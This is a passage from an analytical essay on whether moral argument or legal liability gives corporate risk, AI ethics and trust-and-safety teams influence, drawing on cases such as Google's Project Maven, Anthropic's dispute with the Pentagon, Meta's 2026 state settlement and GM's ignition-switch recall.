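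The mandatory reviews became more like a checklist. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones. In October 2025 it cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews. The order runs for 20 years, so Meta must still review its products in 2026, but it needs fewer privacy experts to do so.

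## 2018 to 2026: AI ethics teams and arguments made without legal force

Facebook's privacy staff could cite a Federal Trade Commission order, but staff at other companies who worried that an AI system was biased, or that an army would use it to find targets, usually had no law to cite. Large technology companies began to hire AI ethics staff in the late 2010s, who had to rely mostly on moral argument or on presenting their concerns as something else. Their record is a good test of what ethical argument can do. The two clearest victories for ethical argument, however, came from outside the ethics teams, from ordinary engineers at Google and from the leadership of Anthropic.

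### Google gives up Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyze drone footage, in a program called Project Maven. Executives played the work down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). By April 2018 about 4,000 employees had signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The petition eventually drew more than 6,400 signatures, and at least 13 employees resigned (The Jerusalem Post, *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*).

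On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let its AI drone contract with the Pentagon lapse in March 2019. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explains that Greene had been trying to break into government cloud services. Google would therefore probably have continued the work if nobody had objected. Legal liability probably doesn't explain the decision, because selling image analysis to the American military was lawful.

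The moral argument clearly persuaded the engineers. It may not have persuaded the executives, who also had to consider how many engineers they would lose and how bad the dispute looked. Ethical conviction can therefore work much as liability does, by making the risky course more damaging to the company. Caution also cost little. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 percent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

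Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years later.

### Google's employees lose in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about 1,000. Management kept the deal and told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the military. The contract says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of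 them, Charlie Bullock, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

The company and the moral objection were much the same in both disputes, and legal liability did little to help either protest, but the employees' bargaining power had changed. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

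This counts against the theory that scarce staff control AI companies. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argues that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, because very few people can build a leading model. An AI technologist had told the author that there were perhaps 100. The essay concedes that executives still control the budgets and that other people replace those who resign. DeepMind employs many of these scarce researchers, and they did not stop the deal. Scarcity gives staff power only if enough of them are willing to leave together, and by 2026 those who objected had fewer places to go because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms.

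Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018, when it gave up a small contract. It could see that the government had just acted against the one laboratory that refused.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the military had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

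Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not foreseen how AI would change surveillance. The company also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Two days later, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred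 military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses because it was suing over them, but its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon alone was worth up to $200 million, and Amodei refused after hearing the larger threat. The government had greatly raised C in the arithmetic of caution, so legal pressure favored giving in and cannot explain his refusal.

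Reputation may have had some influence. Beatrice Nolan reports that when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Anthropic had built its public image on safety and might have suffered more if it had accepted the same terms.

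In this case, the company's leaders held the power. Google's engineers had to force their executives to change course, whereas Amodei ran the negotiations and already believed in the limits. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that leaders who accept a moral argument can make their company follow it, but weaker evidence that a risk team can win with such an argument, since Anthropic's safety staff may not have had to persuade anyone.

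Hegseth also made a moral argument. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, which in his view belonged to the president and the American people rather than "unelected tech executives". In a statement the day before, Amodei had acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. A day after Hegseth formally made the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."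 Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue in public more than its sales, because the Pentagon may still choose another supplier.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On November 20 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.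 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

Anthropic's refusal has lasted longer than many people might have expected, but it may have prevented little harm, because the Pentagon can get powerful models from Anthropic's rivals on looser terms.

### Gebru's exit and the ethics-team cuts

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes her departure as perhaps the highest-profile firing in the field. More than a thousand Google employees protested, but Gebru did not return.

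The Maven protesters had asked Google to give up a side business. Gebru's paper criticized a technology that Google already used in its search engine, so letting ethics staff publish such work freely could have cost the company much more. The protest on Gebru's behalf also began only after executives had made their decision, and reversing it would have meant publicly admitting a mistake.

Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. It said it had moved people from the central team into product groups. That could help, because ethics staff find it easier to change a product early in its design. But it means they work for the managers whose launches they may need to delay. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI.

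In 2021, Twitter's ethics team won a dispute over the software that cropped users' photos. The team found that the software favored white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using it. A lawsuit was unlikely, though users had already embarrassed the company by pointing out the problem. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut the team in early November.

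No law required Microsoft or Twitter to have an ethics team, whereas an FTC order kept Facebook's managers from removing its privacy compliance officers.

### What ethics staff say about their work

Interviews suggest that many ethics jobs depended on outside pressure from the start. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most led teams or had ethics as part of their job. Nearly all said outside pressure was a primary reason their roles existed. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". Another said that as companies matured, responsibility for ethics moved from engineers who acted on principle to directors, executives and lawyers, who could be liable in some countries. This suggests that liability helps ethics work spread through a company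 even when moral conviction starts it.

When an ethics team is expected to save its company money, it has to show that it does. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The researchers call such staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because the staff could not require changes and had to persuade colleagues one at a time. One former intern worked for a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. The intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more by letting harmful activity spread than by slowing it down, but the intern never saw evidence strong enough to do so.

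Frequent reorganisations made this persuasion harder because they broke up the relationships it depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Only one of the six who answered had. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, likewise treat company structure as a main influence on whether such work succeeds. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of that paper, later led the Twitter team that Musk cut.

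Concerns are also less likely to be acted on when they threaten more of the business. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them. They sorted the concerns by scope, from a bug to a feature, a whole product and the company's reason for existing. One engineer's report of a bug in safety software for construction cranes led to a large investigation and a fix. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and thought the business itself was wrong. This engineer said the founders would just answer "Alright, leave, I guess" if an employee threatened to quit unless they shut the company down.

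Ethical argument was not the only pressure in the crane case, because several serious accidents had already made everyone nervous and a collapsing crane is an obvious source of lawsuits. Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers who had ethical concerns to report, so their sample cannot show how common such concerns are. They found that money worries and insecure immigration status kept some people from pressing their objections. A later survey of 421 developers, described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), found that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but this doesn't show that they objected at the time.

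The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, especially if it came with fines. They also wanted legal standards because they had no clear ones of their own. Engineers who tested a model for fairness would ask whether 80 or 85 percent was good enough, and the ethics staff often could not say. Some of the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied had gained influence from vague rules, but a regulator enforced those rules. One person in Metcalf and colleagues' study, however, found ethics work easier without regulation.

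### When moral language persuades managers

One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues said, "I very rarely say 'fairness' or 'ethics'", and some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also avoided moral language. Mayer and colleagues found, in a series of surveys and an experiment, that managers respond better to moral than to economic language, which suggests that this habit can be a mistake. The experiment matters because surveys alone can mislead. Employees with sympathetic managers may feel freer to talk about right and wrong, and would then succeed more often whatever words they used.

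Moral language worked especially well when employees tied it to the company's own values and mission. According to Rice Business, Scott Sonenshein, one of the researchers, advises employees to listen to how their company describes its values and to echo them. In the medicine app example, the head of safety could tell the chief executive that releasing on Monday is wrong. By this account, the argument would be more effective if the head of safety added that the company has always promised to put patients first, because the chief executive could then expect to feel guilty about breaking that promise.

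This result counts against the claim that only liability persuades. If managers responded only to what a decision might cost the company, the business case should have worked better than the moral one, and guilt should have made no difference. But the economic language in the study described how the company would benefit, which is a weaker argument than a lawyer's warning that it will probably be sued. The study therefore shows that moral language can influence managers, but not that it influences them more than a legal threat does.

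Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 both met the condition that Mayer and colleagues identified. Google had used the slogan "Don't Be Evil" and disavowed military work, so the Maven protesters could ask it to live up to its own words. Anthropic's leaders saw the two limits as part of why they founded the company. But a company can change its stated values more easily than it can change a law. By the time Google's employees protested again in 2026, Google had already dropped the weapons pledge that the first protest had won.

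## 2016 to 2026: trust and safety teams, from legal immunity to large settlements

*Trust and safety teams* set and enforce rules against harmful use and harmful design on an online service. They remove threats and child abuse images, investigate scams and study whether features such as endless feeds hurt users. Like AI ethics staff, they often had to argue without legal backing. Congress had deliberately shielded their employers from most lawsuits over what users post, but that protection began to weaken around 2021. We can therefore compare what Meta's safety staff requested when the legal threat was small with what the company accepted once it was large.

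### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. The ruling made it legally safer not to moderate. Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with *Section 230*, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright are among the exceptions.

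Section 230 brought q, the chance of being held liable, close to zero for many harms. Companies built moderation teams anyway. In *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick attributes this mainly to a sense of corporate responsibility and to the need to keep users, who leave a site full of abuse. These motives gave the teams power over individual posts that drove people away, but less power over a feature that harmed some users while keeping most on the app for longer.

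Courts gradually distinguished between what users post and what the company builds. Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after months on Instagram. If her family sues Meta for failing to remove a stranger's video about dieting, Section 230 bars the claim. If they sue over an Instagram filter that reshaped her face, the claim has a better chance because Meta made the filter. A claim that Meta's software recommended hundreds of dieting videos falls in between, because Meta chose videos that other people had made.

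*Lemmon v. Snap* did the most to establish this distinction. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In May 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on anything its users published. Snap removed the filter the next month, after defending it for years. Liability is a likely reason, though Snap said that few people used the filter, so it had little to lose by removing it.

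The same appeals court had held in 2016 that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a service that knows of a danger and fails to warn people about it. Lawyers used both arguments in hundreds of lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, which the federal courts assigned to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. In November 2023 she ruled on the disputed features one by one. She allowed design claims over appearance-altering filters and weak parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred those over the lack of default time limits and nighttime blocks.

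The plaintiffs adapted their arguments to these rulings. In their *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which quotes hundreds of Meta's internal documents, the school districts stressed that harmful "rabbit holes" arise from how Meta's ranking system works, not from any particular post. They said explicitly that they were not asking the court to hold Meta liable for failing to remove posts that made teenagers feel bad about their looks.

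### Four requests inside Meta

The brief is also the best source on what Meta's safety staff wanted. The plaintiffs chose the quotations to win a lawsuit, and Meta has said they relied on cherry-picked documents. But the brief gives dates, cost estimates and sometimes the name of the person who decided, details that interviews with risk staff rarely provide.

TIME reported in November 2025 that, according to the brief, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that Instagram make all teenagers' accounts private by default. Only approved followers can see a private account's posts, which makes it harder for adult strangers to find teenagers. Meta asked its growth team to study the idea, and by 2020 that team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made the change. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended the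 change over the following months, but Meta did not launch it that year.

This defeat matters because the legal team supported the proposal. Ahlawat and colleagues had heard that lawyers could overrule executives, but Meta's lawyers seem to have recommended private accounts without calling them a legal requirement. That claim would have been hard to make in 2020, because no American law clearly required the setting and Section 230 made lawsuits over harmful contact between users hard to win.

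In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery on a face, and it consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom recommended prohibiting them. Margaret Stewart, a vice president responsible for product design and responsible innovation, wanted to keep the ban. According to the school district plaintiffs, an internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations and warned that any restriction was likely to reduce engagement if people went elsewhere.

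Mark Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020. State attorneys general later alleged that he had cited clear demand for the filters and said he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Stewart wrote to Zuckerberg that it was the wrong decision given the risks, and mentioned having a teenage daughter who had been hospitalized partly for body dysmorphia, obsessive distress about one's appearance. Zuckerberg did not reverse the decision despite this direct moral appeal from a senior colleague.

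The defeat was partial, because Zuckerberg told staff not to promote the filters in Instagram's gallery of effects. Meta also told Fortune (2023) that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin color or extreme weight loss. However, a filter can make a girl's nose look narrower without directly promoting surgery.

**Hidden like counts.** In 2019 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a test that hid like counts on posts. Meta researchers found that the change, known internally as Project Daisy, significantly reduced how often teenagers and adults compared their likes with other people's. One employee called it a rare case in which a product change could improve wellbeing for almost everyone. In the tests, advertising revenue fell by 1 percent and time spent fell by 0.29 percent.

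Zuckerberg saw "something nice" in not counting likes but was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive. Meta shelved the change after tests in early 2020 and offered it as an optional setting in 2021. It said publicly that some people found the change helpful and others found it annoying. The school district plaintiffs report that only 0.72 percent of users turned the setting on. One member of a safety team complained that the bar for wellbeing improvements "has been set too high to be achievable".

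Meta's advertising revenue in 2020 was about $84 billion. If the 1 percent loss applied to all of it, the staff's proposal to hide likes would have cost about $840 million a year. Liability alone would have justified that cost only if hiding likes lowered Meta's expected legal bill by as much, and few executives in 2020 would have expected a bill that large. Hiding likes only for teenagers would have cost much less.

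In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice president for global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more people to work on wellbeing. Clegg argued largely from political risk, noting that politicians in several countries were worried about young people's mental health. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who released some of the emails in 2024, said the proposals ranged from 45 to 84 engineers and that Zuckerberg rejected them. A member of Clegg's staff wrote that the package had lost out to other priorities. Blumenthal's office estimated that 84 engineers would have cost about $50 million a quarter, roughly half a percent of Meta's profit at the time.

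Granting this request would have cost Meta little, and it came from one of the company's most senior people. Clegg sent a smaller version in November 2021, after a damaging leak of Meta's research, and still did not get the staff. Cost therefore does not fully explain the refusals.

### Features that almost nobody turned on

Meta often compromised with its safety staff by making protections optional. In 2021 one team developed Take a Break, which suggests that a user stop after a long session. The team wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users. Leaders refused because they regarded default protections as a "one-way door," since removing one later would look very bad. They had some reason to avoid a choice they feared they could not reverse, but refusing the test also kept the team from learning whether the default would help, and so from making a stronger case.

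The school district plaintiffs say that 0.45 percent of users turned on Take a Break. Quiet Mode, which pauses notifications, took six years from first proposal to launch, and 0.26 percent of Instagram users adopted it. The option to hide likes reached only 3.48 percent of young users between January 2023 and March 2025. Meta could point to each feature as evidence that it cared about wellbeing, while the product stayed the same for nearly everyone. This is close to symbolic compliance, although no law required most of the features.

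Legal risk sometimes came up in these disputes but did not settle them. By March 2020 staff had found that a tool that showed people how long they spent on the apps gave wrong totals, and one document warned that publishing bad figures could create "legal liability". Meta considered withdrawing the tool but kept it despite the legal risk, partly because withdrawing it would have hurt its credibility with mental health organisations.

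Other proposals were rejected before anyone studied them closely. One researcher suggested showing posts in chronological order, as many teenagers wanted, and testified that colleagues laughed at the idea because it would lower engagement.

### The losses of 2026

Meta's legal position worsened quickly in 2026. On March 24 a New Mexico jury found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). In April the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about Meta's design.

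The award in Los Angeles was trivial for a company with $59 billion of advertising revenue in a single quarter, but it mattered for what it implied about other cases. A thousand similar awards would total $6 billion, and many more than a thousand people had sued. In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta on August 6 to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and to pay $567 million on top of the earlier penalties to reduce the harm.

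The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in Oakland, refused to rule for Meta in the states' case without a trial. The trial began on August 18 for the first four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Meta signed a settlement a week later, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a court judgment on August 26.

News reports gave different numbers of states because they counted different groups. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) from the state attorneys general and Meta lists 29 states as plaintiffs in the lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that the settlement covers 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta's figure of about $18 billion apparently includes a separate agreement with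 Texas, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which about $12.1 billion is guaranteed. It admitted no wrongdoing. The regular guaranteed payments are about $1.17 billion a year, or half a percent of its advertising revenue at the 2026 rate. The changes to the apps may matter more than the payments, because they reduce the time teenagers spend seeing advertisements.

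### Comparing the requests with the settlement

The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction. It also includes much of what Meta's staff had tried and failed to get.

| Request | Meta's decision at the time | Estimated cost | August 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts by default for teenagers | Not launched in 2020 | 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year | Not a main term, because Meta had since adopted it |
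| Ban on cosmetic-surgery filters | Zuckerberg lifted a temporary ban in May 2020 | Lower engagement, if users went elsewhere | Banned for users under 18 |
| Hidden like counts | Shelved in 2020, optional from 2021 | 1% of advertising revenue | Hidden for users under 18 unless a parent agrees |
| Breaks by default | Optional from 2021 | Lower engagement and revenue | Default pauses or notices after 15, 60 and 90 minutes |
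| 45 to 84 more safety engineers | Refused in 2021 | About $50 million a quarter for 84 | No minimum announced |

The match on filters and likes is close, and the settlement also makes Meta offer teenagers a chronological feed. The states got an outsider with access to the company's records and employees, but they did not get Meta's safety staff more colleagues or a right to stop a launch.

This independent auditor reports to a committee of six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must respond with a plan that the auditor approves, and the auditor must publish summaries of its reports. The auditor can demand internal data and messages, except those protected by legal privilege, whereas the assessor under Facebook's first privacy order had relied on the company's managers. Some Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the deal, Swift (2026) reported,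 and New Mexico had not obtained one in its court order.

Meta could still comply only on paper. Videos of at least 22 minutes and messaging do not count toward the daily limit, so Meta could keep teenagers on its apps by steering them toward longer videos before they reach the limit. Even if the mandatory pauses do not work well, Meta is presumed to comply as long as it has assessed them, considered changes and recorded why it made none. The audit lasts five years, and so do the time limits unless Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar ones.

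The agreement also addresses executives' argument that removing the filters might drive users to competitors. About $5 billion of the money reaches the states only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable time limits and other conditions are met. State attorneys general therefore have a large financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. If they succeed, caution will put Meta at less of a disadvantage, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram will have fewer alternatives.

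As of early December 2026, most of the product changes are not yet due. The pauses and the chronological feed are due by late December and the daily limit by late February 2027, so it is too early to know whether teenagers will be better off.

### Did liability cause the change?

The comparison supports liability as the explanation because the company, its controlling shareholder and many of the disputed features stayed the same. The staff's evidence of harm had been available since 2020. The biggest change was the greater chance that somebody outside the company could use it in court. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which the states had obtained through discovery. So the research, which had not persuaded Meta's executives earlier, helped persuade them once other people could show it to a jury.

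But the verdicts cannot have started the negotiations. State attorneys general and Meta told the court that they had been negotiating for more than two years, so the talks began by the summer of 2024, long before any jury had ruled. Meta's losses in 2026 may have made it accept stricter terms, or may only have made it agree sooner to terms it had nearly accepted. The threat of a trial existed throughout the talks, so this timing weakens the argument that the verdicts produced the settlement more than the argument that legal liability did.

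Regulation and a rival's example explain Instagram's first move to private accounts better than American lawsuits do. In July 2021 Instagram made accounts private by default for new users under 16. The states had not yet sued, and Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, did not leak thousands of internal documents until that fall. A British code requiring strong default privacy settings for children was due to take full effect five weeks after Instagram's change, and TikTok had already made accounts private for users under 16 that January. In September 2024 Instagram extended the default to younger teenagers who already had accounts and to new users of 16 and 17. By then dozens of states had sued, but lawmakers in several countries were also threatening stricter rules.

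The leak itself had some effect. Within weeks of the first news stories, Meta paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. It launched Take a Break the day before Mosseri testified in the Senate in December 2021. Both look like quick concessions to public anger. But Meta conceded only as much as the immediate pressure required. Take a Break remained optional, and Clegg's request for staff failed.

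Public anger and legal liability also reinforced each other. James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, attributed the settlement to mounting lawsuits, Meta's losses in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and parents' growing anger (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Angry parents vote for attorneys general and sit on juries. The Wisconsin Department of Justice dates the attorneys general's joint investigation to 2021, the year of the leak. Without public anger there might have been fewer lawsuits, but anger alone had not made Meta hide likes or ban the filters in the five years after the leak.

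The settlement also shows that plaintiffs can get more from a legal threat than a court would order. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 barred design claims over missing time limits and nighttime blocks. The states obtained both in the settlement, and their two-hour limit is stricter than the one a judge ordered for New Mexico after a trial. Meta settled to end a large and unpredictable risk, and could do so partly by agreeing to changes that the plaintiffs might never have won in court. Uncertain liability had also helped American privacy officers, but here the attorneys general did the bargaining, not Meta's safety staff.

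### Twitter's cuts and Europe's required compliance staff

Twitter shows what can happen to a trust and safety team when an owner wants to cut it and no rule protects it. Soon after buying the company in 2022, Elon Musk dismissed about half its staff, saying it was losing more than $4 million a day. The trust and safety team lost only about 15 percent of its people in that round, according to its head, Yoel Roth, who resigned days later. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator reported that the company, by then called X, had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent since the takeover and its safety engineers by 80 percent.

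American law gave these employees almost no protection. Section 230 lets a company moderate but does not require it to, and the Federal Trade Commission's order against Twitter covered privacy and security, not moderation. Advertisers did impose a cost. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, partly because brands did not want to appear beside offensive posts. X later hired some moderators but did not rebuild the old team. Reputation protects a risk team only if the person in charge is willing to respond to lost revenue, and Musk could ignore the loss because he controlled a private company.

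The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have compliance staff. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services could cause serious harm, including to minors, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. They must also have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. Its head reports directly to the company's top management body, can warn that body about risks and cannot be removed without its approval. The European Commission can also fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

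These duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, after Musk had made his staff cuts. They would not have forbidden those cuts, because the Act protects the head of compliance but sets no minimum number of moderators. In May 2024 the Commission noted that X had cut its moderators by almost another 20 percent since its previous report and had reduced its coverage of EU languages from eleven to seven. The Commission could demand an explanation, which no American regulator could have done in 2022, but only after the moderators had gone.

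Meta has had to maintain an independent compliance function in Europe since 2023. In April 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13, and in July it made another that their addictive design broke the law, according to PPC Land. Meta can still contest both. The July findings concerned endless scrolling, automatic video playback, notifications and personalised recommendations, several of which Meta's researchers had warned about as early as 2017. If the Commission is right, the compliance staff did not get those features changed despite nearly three years of guaranteed access to top management.

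## How fear of lawsuits can silence risk teams, 2014 to 2026

Meta's own research helped state attorneys general win a $17 billion settlement because it showed what the company knew. A company that expects such a case can protect itself through *knowledge avoidance*, which means not studying a risk, not recording it, or hiding the record.

A written warning can raise q, the chance of being held liable, because an injured customer's lawyers can use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. That proof can also lead to *punitive damages*, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to limit who studies risks, what they write and who reads it.

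Suppose the makers of the medicine app have not yet looked for dangerous errors, and the safety group proposes a cheap study. If patients were injured and won in court, the company would owe $5 billion in damages. If liability depends on what the company knew, q might be 5 percent without the study and 60 percent with it. If it doesn't, q might be 60 percent either way. The table shows the company's expected costs, including $40 million for a three-month delay.

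| Rule | Release without a study | Study, then release anyway | Study, then wait three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability depends on knowledge | $12.5 million | $150 million | $130 million |
| Liability does not depend on knowledge | $150 million | $150 million | $130 million |

Under the first rule, a finished study helps the safety group because waiting is then $20 million cheaper than releasing, but the company does best if nobody does the study. Under the second rule, the company saves nothing by not knowing, so any study that costs less than $20 million is worth paying for. The second rule has this effect only if q is high. If q were 5 percent regardless of what the company knew, studying and waiting would cost $47.5 million, while releasing without a study would still cost $12.5 million.

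Companies can avoid learning about dangers by not doing the research, by softening the language of reports, or by routing the work through lawyers so that *attorney-client privilege*, the right to keep legal advice confidential, protects it from discovery in a lawsuit. Managers can then miss a danger because the report understates it, or never see the report because it is privileged.

### General Motors and the word "stall"

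For about a decade, General Motors (GM) failed to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the power steering and airbags. GM began the recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) recounts that GM sent its dealers a notice in February 2005 that mentioned the potential for a "stall" and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. That December, GM sent a bulletin about the problem to dealers and to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. GM had removed the word "stall" from a draft of the bulletin, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Staff considered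 it a "hot" word that could draw the regulator's attention.

By 2008 GM was teaching employees which words to avoid. CNNMoney reported that the words included "deathtrap", "widowmaker" and "rolling sarcophagus". In the training material, GM also warned that the word "defect" "can be regarded as a legal admission", according to KSL's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*.

Some of this was good advice. GM suggested that an employee describe how many seconds a car's windshield wipers ran before they stopped, which would help an engineer more than the word "deathtrap". But engineers who avoid "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" cannot easily tell their colleagues which problems require a recall. Valukas concluded that the training contributed to the lack of urgency, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Some employees also took no notes at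 safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers did not want a paper trail, whether or not any lawyer had told them so.

Fear of lawsuits does not explain the whole delay. The 2008 training came too late to affect the 2005 bulletin, and many engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience because they did not realise that the airbags would fail. Avoiding alarming words probably made that mistake harder to correct.

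It also did not protect GM. Insurance Journal reported that the company's lawyers had failed to heed warnings that it could be liable for punitive damages. Valukas found that top executives knew few details about the switch, but his law firm also worked for GM, which is a reason to be cautious about findings that favor its leaders. In May 2014 GM paid a $35 million fine for reporting the defect late, about two hours' worth of its revenue. In 2015 it paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding the defect. By then GM had a program that encouraged employees to speak up about safety.

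### Meta's virtual reality research

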